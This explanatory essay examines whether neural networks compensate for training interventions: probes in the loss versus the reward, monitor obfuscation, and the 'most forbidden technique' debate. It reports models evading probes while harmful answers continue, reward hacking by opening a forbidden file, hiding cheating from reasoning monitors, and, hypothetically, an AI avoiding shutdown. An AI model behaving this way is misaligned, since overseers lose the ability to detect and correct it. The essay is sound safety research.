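# Do neural networks learn to compensate for interventions applied during training?

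## Interventions in training and what a network can do about them

An intervention in training is a change that researchers make to a neural network's activations, gradients, loss or reward while it is still learning its ordinary task. In the 1990s, engineers were already adding noise to networks during training to stop them from fitting accidental patterns in the data. More recent interventions target particular behaviours. For example, developers may find the pattern of activity that accompanies dishonest answers in a language model and penalise the model whenever that pattern appears. During an intervention, training keeps changing the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, so the network may not learn what the researchers intended.

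### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and only training changes them. Its activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input. A loss function measures how bad the output is as a single number. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new examples. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient, working backward through the layers from the output.

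Only the loss guides training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that training does not favor either of two features that lower the loss equally well. An intervention in a middle layer also changes the gradients that backpropagation sends to earlier layers and the activations that later layers receive, so the whole network can adjust.

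Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In older networks each layer replaced the representation that it received, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, whereas a transformer layer adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes from the vector it received and adds to that vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes this running sum as a shared residual stream that the layers read from and write to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons transform each token's vector on its own. Because the contributions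 add up, several layers can supply the same information, and deleting one contribution leaves the rest of the sum in place.

A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space. If a unit vector $v$ points along the direction for "this request is harmful", the product $v^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the stream strengthens it. We can estimate $v$ by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Barez and colleagues regard linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also caution that a direction that controls refusals, for example, may not be the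 only place where a model represents refusal.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then shape its behaviour in a shorter phase. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example responses, and the loss falls as the model assigns those responses a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) note in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that a single reward number has to represent many goals at once, such as helpfulness and honesty. It can therefore also reward properties that just happen to accompany good answers in the data.

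### Kinds of intervention

Researchers intervene at several points in this machinery:

- Deleting a part, or ablation. They set a component's output to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. To delete a direction $v$ from an activation $z$, they replace $z$ with $z - (v^\top z)v$.
- Adding a vector. A steering vector, which they add to the activations of a chosen layer, strengthens or weakens a behaviour. Some researchers add the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and take it away afterwards, a technique known as preventative steering.
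- Adding noise. They disturb activations at random or, as in dropout, switch off a random selection of units at each step.
- Attacking the inputs. In adversarial training they search for small changes to an input that make the network fail, then train on the altered inputs.
- Putting a probe's score in the loss. The model pays a penalty when its activations look, to the probe, like the unwanted behaviour.
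- Putting a probe's score in the reward. The probe marks down a response that the model has already written.

Bhalla and colleagues group steering and probe-based rewards with two methods that don't act on the model's internals: filtering the training data and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly requests the unwanted trait. In their account, all four methods provide another explanation for the trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to acquire it. To test this, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning set to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, and used new preference pairs for the same purpose in the next stage. The interventions substantially reduced the traits, although filtering out individual tokens worked less reliably for broad, diffuse ones.

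The last two items on the list differ in whether gradients pass through the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, add a probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary language-modelling loss. They freeze the probe's weights, but backpropagation still passes through the probe into the model and computes how to change each of the model's weights to lower the score. Some of those changes make the text less toxic, while others alter only the activations that the probe reads. When the score is part of the reward instead, the model receives a number for each finished response and no information about how its activations produced that number.

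Fel and colleagues show the contrast in the gradient itself. Let $\tau$ be a response, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes it, $z$ the probe's score and $\rho(z)$ the penalty. For a single score, the gradient of the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\right]$$

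The left-hand term changes which responses the model tends to write. The right-hand term changes the score a given response receives, and it disappears when researchers detach the score, that is, treat it as a plain number. Even a detached score can drift, because it is computed from the activations of a network that is still changing. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) avoids this during training by taking the score from a frozen copy of the original model, run on the student model's responses. Combined with probes that flagged doubtful claims for correction, this method made a 12-billion-parameter model 58% less likely to state falsehoods.

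### Four possible outcomes

An intervention is absorbed when the network's weights have shifted to cancel it. Similarly, a driver whose car pulls to the left soon learns to hold the wheel a little to the right, and when the fault is repaired, the car veers right until the habit fades. In the simplest case, a layer computes $Wz + b$, where $b$ is an adjustable constant. If researchers add a fixed vector $c$ to $z$, the output moves by $Wc$, and training can restore it exactly by changing $b$ to $b - Wc$. If they then remove $c$, the output is off by $-Wc$.

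A network has routed around an intervention when it produces the same behaviour by another path while the intervention remains fully in effect, much as commuters still get to work by another bridge when one is closed. The network's weights don't have to cancel the intervention, so removing it need not cause an error in the opposite direction.

Behaviour is obfuscated when it continues but no longer registers on the detector that researchers used in training. A team at ETH Zurich and institutes in Tübingen saw this in language models that answered harmful requests. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen probe moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the harmful answers continued. Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, which backpropagation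 lacks. The objection is fair, and "obfuscated" here describes only a result and implies no motive.

The drivers may also slow down along the whole street, which is the change in behaviour the city intended when it put up the camera. This change can occur together with damage to the detector, so the outcomes are harder to tell apart than the traffic examples suggest.

### Telling the outcomes apart

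The direct test for absorption is to remove the intervention. If the weights have shifted to cancel it, the network will err in the direction opposite to the intervention's effect, but the improvement will remain if the network has learned the intended behaviour.

To find out whether a network has compensated for an intervention, researchers keep applying it, check whether the behaviour persists, and look for the path that now produces it. They can delete further components or fit a new probe to the remaining activations. A new probe is needed because, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows, deleting the single direction that a probe used does not remove the information it read. When a whole subspace is erased, no linear probe that the researchers could fit recovers that information. Deletion tests can be hard to interpret because common interventions often push activations outside the range that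 the network normally produces, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the behaviour breaks down after a deletion, the abnormal activations may be responsible more than the loss of the deleted part.

For obfuscation, researchers need a measure of behaviour that does not rely on the training detector, together with a fresh reading of the internals. Wehner and Fritz compare three sets of probes: the ones used in training, held-out probes from before training that never influenced it, and new probes fitted to the finished model. Fel and colleagues arrange the possible readings in five levels, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

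| Level | What reads the concept | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | The old monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is present, perhaps in a form no linear probe can read |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the network |
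| 5 | A different model that examines the input or output | An outside observer can detect it, whatever the internals show |

Results can differ greatly between levels for the same network, and a test that stops at level 2 can miss information the network still has. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier while a standard erasure method removed the linear trace of the background at one layer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the original direction scored 0.44 at detecting the background and a new linear probe scored 0.59. But nonlinear probes scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

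A failed detector does not prove that the behaviour has continued, either. In another of their experiments, a language model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, while a forbidden file contained the exact number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising the model with a probe almost eliminated this behaviour. When gradients passed through the probe, however, its accuracy at recognising forbidden file calls fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. This was tested on recorded attempts by the original model, which contained such calls, and a new linear probe recognised them with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. Because the model had almost stopped opening the file, this was not obfuscation by the definition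 above, but a developer with only the old probe could not have known that.

### What the outcome may depend on

Whether gradients reached the detector made a large difference in that experiment. Probes whose scores affected training only through the reward kept an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90. Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two models against harmful answers. The original probe's score fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when gradients passed through it, but stayed at 0.84 or above when the probe served as a reward. Models can still exploit a score when no gradient passes through the detector. After extended training on a reward from a frozen copy, the models drifted into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

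The outcome also depends heavily on whether another solution fits the data as well as the one the intervention discourages. Fel and colleagues built a set of 2,066 bird photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could reach the same training accuracy using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. Penalizing its use of the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. They also studied a small artificial network in which the forbidden feature carried information available nowhere else. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it, and the loss kept pushing the network to recover the feature. In the simplest version of the model, the feature began to return immediately after its removal,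 at a rate that depended on how closely it correlated with the remaining error.

Interventions can also be fixed, random or adaptive. A constant can cancel a fixed vector, as the algebra above shows, but not a disturbance that changes unpredictably at every step. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes using this fact to train language models to report one of their own internal signals. During training, the researchers overwrote the signal with random values and asked the model to report them. A model that guessed from clues in the text would be wrong, so it had to use the signal itself.

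An adaptive intervention is updated as the network changes, for example by retraining a probe at intervals or computing a new attack for the current weights. Evidence on its effects is mixed. Fel and colleagues repeatedly located the forbidden feature's direction in their small network and deleted it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the feature grew back in a form that a linear probe could detect. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe detected the feature almost perfectly and the network kept using it. That result comes from a single run of a toy model. In language models, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that continuously updated probes greatly reduced harmful answers and that a newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. One likely reason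 for the difference is that the toy network needed the feature for its task, whereas nothing in the language models' training rewarded harmful answers.

Wehner and Fritz ask a practical question for developers, which is whether training against probes still lets them detect the behaviour that the probes were meant to catch. A model's internals are attractive both as a training signal and for inspecting the finished model, because they may reveal what its outputs do not, such as whether it behaved well only because it was being observed. Safety researchers disagree about whether one set of tools can serve both purposes. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several uncertainties, including how much harder a probe is to defeat when no gradients pass through it, and whether training against a frozen probe leaves a new probe able to read the finished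 model.

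## The view that training defeats whatever it is pressed against

The best-known argument against training on a model's internals is item 27 of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning internal activity directed at ends that the developers do not share, partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

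Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how the pressure divides between the two effects, and he cites no experiment. He explains in neighbouring items on the list why he thought the loss would be serious. An AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive its overseers, so they cannot rely on its behaviour to find out whether it is deceptive and must look at its internals. Learning that a moderately capable system is plotting does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't, so it is tempting to use the discovery as a training signal.

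Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers study M with a technique T. He writes that they may train on X, but never on M or T. He argues that developers rely on T to detect misbehaviour, so training on it teaches the model to defeat it, and they lose their view "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on". His claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's because he expects the loss to come quickly and allows no exceptions. He was responding to OpenAI work in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised suspicious written reasoning and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

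### The argument step by step

A detector measures a proxy for what it is meant to detect. A deception probe, for example, computes a score from the model's activations, and that score was higher on the deceptive examples used to build the probe. When researchers add this score to the loss, they penalize high scores rather than deception itself.

Many internal states can produce the same behaviour. In a layer with 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe measures one direction. The activations can move along 4,095 other independent directions without changing the probe's score, and later layers can learn to use any of them.

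Gradient descent follows whatever lowers the total loss. Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly, at a task loss of $L_h$, or cheat, at a lower loss of $L_c$. The detector adds a penalty $\lambda$ for any cheating that it recognises. The totals are

$$\text{open cheating: } L_c+\lambda \qquad \text{honest work: } L_h \qquad \text{hidden cheating: } L_c$$

Hidden cheating has the lowest loss whatever the size of $\lambda$. A heavier penalty raises the loss of open cheating but doesn't change the gap between hidden cheating and honest work. The penalty therefore pushes the network partly to stop cheating and partly to hide it. This ranking assumes that hiding adds nothing to the loss. If it added more than $L_h - L_c$, honest work would have a lower loss than hidden cheating, and if cheating had no advantage over honest work to begin with, the loss would not favour keeping it.

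Another item on Yudkowsky's list gives a reason why nothing else in training would correct misbehaviour once it escapes the detector, which supplied the only penalty for it. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss until gradient descent corrects the belief. An aim that scores well on every training case but goes wrong elsewhere causes no such errors, so reality does not "hit back" against it, as Yudkowsky puts it.

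The ranking compares end points but does not show which of them training will reach. Mowshowitz accepts that fooling a monitor is harder to learn than behaving well. He expects a model to be caught at first, to stop misbehaving under a little pressure, and to learn to fool the monitor under a lot more. He would therefore predict an early improvement, so a short experiment with a good result is weak evidence against him.

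An obvious precaution is to detach the detector's score so that no gradient passes through it. Mowshowitz quotes a parody by a writer known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the model's reasoning in a box that stops gradients and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model adds some pressure. Baker and colleagues raise a milder worry. If developers repair only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, they may steer the model toward the ones the monitor misses, although the team had found no evidence of this.

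Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes how such selection could work in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Suppose that a probe for deception lowers the reward, and that the system happens to come up with a deceptive plan the probe cannot recognise. Although no gradient created the plan, it escapes the penalty, so the next update makes it more likely. Partly hidden versions may also earn enough reward to lead training toward it. On this account, detaching the probe's score from the gradient removes the most direct route to obfuscation but leaves a slower one that depends on chance discoveries.

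### Why one detector has to stay out of training

Developers already train on outputs, which are also a proxy for what they want. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes that he sees no fundamental reason to allow this and forbid training on internals. Bronson Schoen's answer, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), is that the difference lies in what developers can still check. A model's internal computation produces its written reasoning, which leads to the output. Developers who have trained on outputs can still check the reasoning, and those who have also trained on the reasoning can still check the internals. If they train on the internals too, they have nothing further back to check. When bad behaviour disappears after training on internals, Schoen writes,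 "the obvious possibility is that now you've just got obfuscated internals".

What he wants is a held-out detector, one that has played no part in training. The same post retells an example by Matt MacDermott that puts numbers on its value. A developer has a list of training recipes, 90% of which produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but small changes to a model's weights are enough to fool it. If the developer penalises failure during training, every model learns to pass, and the chance that a given model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead leaves the test out of training, discards each model that fails and tries another recipe, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

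$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The same test produces a fivefold improvement in one role and none in the other. The restraint also requires more training, because only 18% of the models pass and the developer therefore needs between five and six full training runs, on average, for each model accepted. MacDermott also assumes that the test is easy to fool, and whether that is true of a real detector is disputed.

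Nanda replies to Schoen that "internals" covers many different tools. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work, and if probes for one concept break, probes for others may survive. This weakens the claim that developers have no fallback if training against internals goes wrong, because they could train on one tool and keep another in reserve. They would still need that reserve, and the argument now depends on how often two tools fail together.

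Some who hold the view apply it to outputs too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that John Wentworth considers training on human ratings a uniquely terrible method of alignment, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to notice. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers use to make language models helpful and honest. Mowshowitz's rule is more practical, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can still make a model's reasoning look misleadingly safe. The model may learn to write safe-looking answers and then do the same in its reasoning. And since each token depends on those before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

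### The criticism of Goodfire

Goodfire became a commercial target for this argument in February 2026, when it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In the same week, the company set out its plans in an essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. The essay proposes "closed-loop control", in which developers would see what a model is about to learn from each training example and decide which parts it should learn.

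Goodfire gives the example of a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many labelled directions, to estimate how strongly the gradient acts on each direction. A developer could then keep the improvement in maths and reject the pirate voice. Goodfire concedes that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept, and that naive training against a probe teaches the model to evade the probe. It maintains that other algorithms avoid both problems.

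The next day Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether the company was managing the risks properly. Benson saw a possible difference from the forbidden technique, in that Goodfire would choose among components of a gradient and not simply penalise bad thoughts. Commenters answered that this helps only if the developers understand all the components. Their point is easy to put in symbols. Write the gradient as

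$$g = g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n + r$$

where each $g_i$ has a label and $r$ is whatever the tool could not interpret. Rejecting $g_1$ leaves $r$ untouched. If the data still reward pirate speech, $r$ can carry the lesson, and so can any component with a wrong or incomplete label. The commenters ran no experiment. Still, Goodfire's admission about deleted directions describes the same failure in a simpler method, so the burden falls on the company to show why its better algorithms escape it.

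Other critics worried about who would buy the technology. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one commenter believed that Goodfire planned to make money by helping the leading AI companies train on internals, and objected that "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment". Nanda replied that, from talking to the company, he was fairly sure this was not its main plan. The reply came as a relief, but no one in the discussion established where else investors expected more than a billion dollars of profit to come from.

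Schoen complained that developers across the industry assume a method doesn't cause obfuscation unless someone has already shown that it does, and use it if it helps. For example, he said, Anthropic had at first trained against its models' written reasoning, and OpenAI needed a whole paper to make the case that doing so causes obfuscation. He said OpenAI also kept using deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, without showing that it leaves their reasoning honest. Schoen called this a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". Nanda thought outsiders could easily run the missing experiments, but that proving obfuscation would not be enough. Critics would also have to show either that the method didn't work or that the tool it broke was useful. He thought this was simple for written reasoning, but that researchers had not yet shown much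 use for models' internals beyond probes that detect misuse.

### What the view predicts

Byrnes calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz "100% right" for straightforward training of language models, but he names two conditions under which it would fail. One is an interpretability tool thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. The other is a system in which the detector reads one part and the reward trains another. He believes that the human brain works this way. We feel compassion when we merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read our beliefs and turn them into reward. That reward changes what we want, while we keep updating our beliefs according to whether our predictions come true. Language models have no such division, and their training can alter the activations that a probe reads.

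Even people who favour training on internals accept part of the argument. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* calls this training the most promising path to alignment, but warns that some versions of it end up "nuking your ability to interpret the model" without lasting progress. The dispute is therefore about how widely the argument applies.

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz wrote about detectors. The same reasoning extends to steering vectors and deleted directions, because there too the loss may reward the network for getting back what the intervention took away. In that general form the view makes predictions that experiments can contradict:

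| Intervention | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector's score in the loss, while the task still rewards the behaviour | The score falls further than the behaviour does, and the gap grows with more training | Both fall together and stay down through long training |
| A detector's score in the reward only | Obfuscation takes longer but still appears | The detector stays accurate and the behaviour stays rare |
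| A probe that researchers keep retraining | The property becomes hard to read with any similar tool | New detectors, unlike the training probe, still work |
| A deleted or shifted direction that the task needs | The network cancels the change or finds another path | The behaviour stays away although the data still reward it |

The forbidden-file experiment by Fel and colleagues supports only a narrow form of the view. Training through the probe defeated that probe, as the view predicts, but the behaviour still changed and a new probe still worked. Fel and colleagues also found that probes used as rewards held up better. This goes against the guess of a commenter on Nanda's essay that putting a probe in the reward would do wider damage than backpropagating through it.

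These tests tell us little without a measure of the behaviour that training could not have corrupted. If no detector finds the behaviour, someone who holds the view can reply that it has changed into a form the detectors miss. Mowshowitz points out that a true measure of cheating may be impossible to construct in practice. Experimenters therefore often plant an opportunity to cheat that they can recognise with certainty, then compare the model's actions with the detector's output.

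## The view that gradient descent takes the easiest route, which designers can choose

Honest work has a lower loss than hidden cheating whenever $\kappa$, the loss that hiding adds, is greater than $L_h - L_c$, the advantage of cheating. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz consider cases in which $\kappa$ is small and $L_h - L_c$ is large. Researchers who defend training on internals reply that designers influence both quantities. They can raise $\kappa$ by choosing a detector that is hard to fool, or lower $L_h - L_c$ by choosing a task on which honest work does almost as well as cheating.

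In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that gradient descent takes the path of least resistance. He writes that researchers who intervene in training challenge gradient descent to find a way to break the intervention. If the network can do well on the task only by breaking it, the intervention must withstand the full pressure of training. If the network can also do well in a way the researchers accept, the intervention "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred", which he calls a much lower bar.

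Suppose the unwanted solution has a loss of 0.30 and an acceptable one has a loss of 0.32. Evading the intervention is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.02 to the loss. If the only alternative is to fail the task with a loss of 0.90, evasion remains worthwhile until it adds 0.60. The experiments by Fel and colleagues fit this pattern. The intervention worked on the classifier that could use the bird instead of the background, but not on the small network that had no substitute for its forbidden feature.

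Gradient descent moves in small steps, so the distance to a solution also matters. A network may settle on an honest solution a few steps away even if a hidden cheat further away has a slightly lower loss. In this argument, an "easy" solution can therefore mean one with a low final loss or one that training reaches quickly.

Nanda expects interventions to work best when they shape how a model generalises, since there is often more than one way to fit the same training examples. For instance, models fine-tuned on insecure code can become malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. A model could also fit those examples by learning only to write insecure code, so an intervention against general malice leaves it another way to do well. Nanda says this is why concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes unwanted directions during fine-tuning, "seems to somewhat work".

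Nanda notes that behaviour is also only a proxy, so a model can learn to exploit a rating of its behaviour just as it can learn to fool a probe. A reply under the essay adds that reward models, which developers have long used to score responses, are close to probes, because they can consist of a linear layer on a language model's final activations. Training against them did no obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network, and the model in training can change the reward model's input only by writing different text. Reward models are therefore a better precedent for running a probe on a frozen copy of the model than for running one on the model itself.

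### Not fighting gradient descent

Similarly, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, made it a key principle of the company's February 2026 essay that an intervention should not fight gradient descent. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient breaks this rule, and McGrath agrees that it fails. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, he explains that components supporting pirate speech exist all over the model, so if a developer edits the gradient halfway through, "it'll just use one of the later ones".

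This happens because backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first. Let $g$ be the gradient at layer $\ell$ and $v$ the pirate direction. The developer replaces $g$ with $g-(v^\top g)v$ and passes the result backward, so only the layers before $\ell$ receive the edited gradient. The layers after $\ell$ have already received their full gradients, and they keep learning to turn the activations into pirate speech. The earlier layers can also learn to produce pirate speech, because any part of the pirate signal that does not lie along $v$ still reaches them.

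McGrath prefers methods that leave the network with less to learn about the unwanted trait. His main example is inoculation prompting. If the prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, pirate speech in the training text is no surprise. In a simplified case, the model chooses between pirate and plain wording and gives the pirate wording a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is an internal score. When the training text uses the pirate wording, the loss is $-\log p$, and

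$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial a} = 1-p$$

is the strength with which training pushes the score up. With an ordinary prompt, $p$ might be 0.05 and the push 0.95. If the prompt asks for pirate speech and $p$ rises to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, which is 19 times weaker. The model still has as much to learn about the maths.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, draws the same distinction in the interview. He wants to reshape the loss so that the gradient no longer points toward the unwanted behaviour, rather than block updates. He considers preventative steering one way to do this.

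A fixed prompt, however, doesn't adapt to what each example teaches. When Goodfire broke down the gradient from its pirate text, it found that training would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which few developers would think to mention in a prompt. In the long term, McGrath plans to have a language model inspect the gradient from each example, compare it with a written constitution, and decide what the network should learn.

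Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that this is possible. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises its product Silico as "the first platform for intentional model design", and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company's deals start in the seven figures. McGrath said that Goodfire was withholding some of its methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they turned out to be dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its algorithms for choosing among parts of the gradient avoid the failure he describes. One reader of Benson's question about the company was reminded of "a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine". The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, which Goodfire presents as its first concrete demonstration, did not test such algorithms, because it used probes as rewards rather than selecting parts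 of the gradient.

Some of the company's statements are easier to believe because they go against its own interest. McGrath wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *themanxloiner's shortform*, that he would endorse using such techniques in training a leading model only if someone first found a strong way to keep an independent test. Balsam said in the interview that he would not currently recommend using them to make a model less deceptive.

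### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes accepts the warning for language models but would like a differently built AI to learn from readings of its own thoughts. He argues in *Reward Function Design* that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is effectively a penalty for getting caught, and he expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught. A reward that also depends on thoughts could separate the two. Besides compassion, he gives the example of someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. They still don't feel safe, because believing the spider is nearby is unpleasant even when they can't see it.

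His design, set out in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, has two boxes. The beliefs box holds a learned model of the world, and prediction errors correct it. The desires box takes a thought or plan from the beliefs box and gives it a score, which is positive if the plan seems good. Rewards train the desires box. Byrnes suggests treating the score as a linear function of the beliefs, so that $V(b)=w^\top b$, where $b$ is the activity in the beliefs box. With temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning to predict reward, the two update rules are

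$$\text{beliefs: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta E \qquad\qquad \text{desires: } w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\, b_t$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(b_{t+1}) - V(b_t)$$

Here $\theta$ and $w$ are the weights of the two boxes, $E$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are the step sizes, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later value. The reward $r_t$ depends partly on what an interpretability tool finds in $b_t$.

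The tool's reading therefore changes $w$ but does not appear in the rule for $\theta$. Byrnes concludes that no gradient pushes the system to represent a deceptive plan in a form the tool cannot recognise.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote conceding that this was too simple, because reward can still reinforce an evasive plan that arises by chance. The separation prevents rewards from rewriting beliefs, but rewards still affect which thoughts the system returns to. He suspects that something similar happens in some autistic adults, who find their innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to direct their attention to avoid triggering it, although they understand perfectly well what the other person feels. He still considers his design much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, because the reward cannot directly create an evasive plan.

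Nobody in the discussion knew how to build this separation into a language model. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which controls the weights that a training signal can update. Rewards based on the model's internals would then change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and it is unclear how to create them without making the model less competitive.

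### How to compare methods

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point that training against a detector both improves behaviour and damages the detector, but argues that the ratio between the two effects can vary enormously. It gives the example of 32 attempts at a task, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, because an accurate probe misses few cheats. Reinforcement learning that favours those 16 will mostly strengthen honesty. If gradients pass through the probe, however, training can immediately lower the probe's score by shifting the network's activations, without relying on cheats that the probe happens to miss.

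A small model makes the comparison exact. Let $u$ measure how far the behaviour has improved and $m$ how far the activations have moved out of the probe's view, and let the probe's score be $s = s_0 - \alpha u - \beta m$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the effects of the two changes on the score. A gradient step changes $u$ in proportion to $\alpha$ and $m$ in proportion to $\beta$. The share of the fall in the score that comes from better behaviour is

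$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

Only a tenth of the fall reflects real improvement if moving the activations is three times as effective as improving the behaviour, but nine tenths does if it is a third as effective. On this basis, the post predicts the following order from worst results to best: backpropagating through a probe, using the probe as a reward, running the probe on a frozen copy, and Byrnes's design.

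The ratio also depends on what the detector measures. One proposal is to judge a training method by how well its detector captures the cause of the behaviour, and so by whether the network could disguise what the detector measures without impairing its own reasoning. Suppose an AI avoids shutdown because it can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running. A linear probe may measure a direction that only correlates with such plans, and the network can easily change that direction while planning as before. A detector that tracked the inference from "I will be shut down" to "I will fail" would be much harder to evade, because the AI needs that inference to arrive at the plan. Such a detector raises $\kappa$, but it still has to outweigh whatever the AI gains from the behaviour. Training a probe on labelled examples does not guarantee that it measures such a cause, so anyone who trains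 against one needs a separate reason to think that it does.

### Where the views part

Nanda, McGrath and Byrnes agree that networks can learn to evade detectors. Unlike Mowshowitz, they expect the result to depend on the task and the method. If two training runs used the same probe, penalty and length of training, and differed only in how hard the honest solution was to find, Nanda's argument implies that the probe could keep working in one run and fail in the other. Mowshowitz would expect it to fail in both, though perhaps later in one.

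A July 2026 review of the debate, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, uses this idea to reconcile two results. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, models learned to evade probes when the reward required them to produce the harmful text the probes detected. No honest response could earn that reward. In Goodfire's hallucination experiment, the probe kept working, and the model could do well by stating facts it knew and admitting ignorance otherwise. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of a frozen copy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

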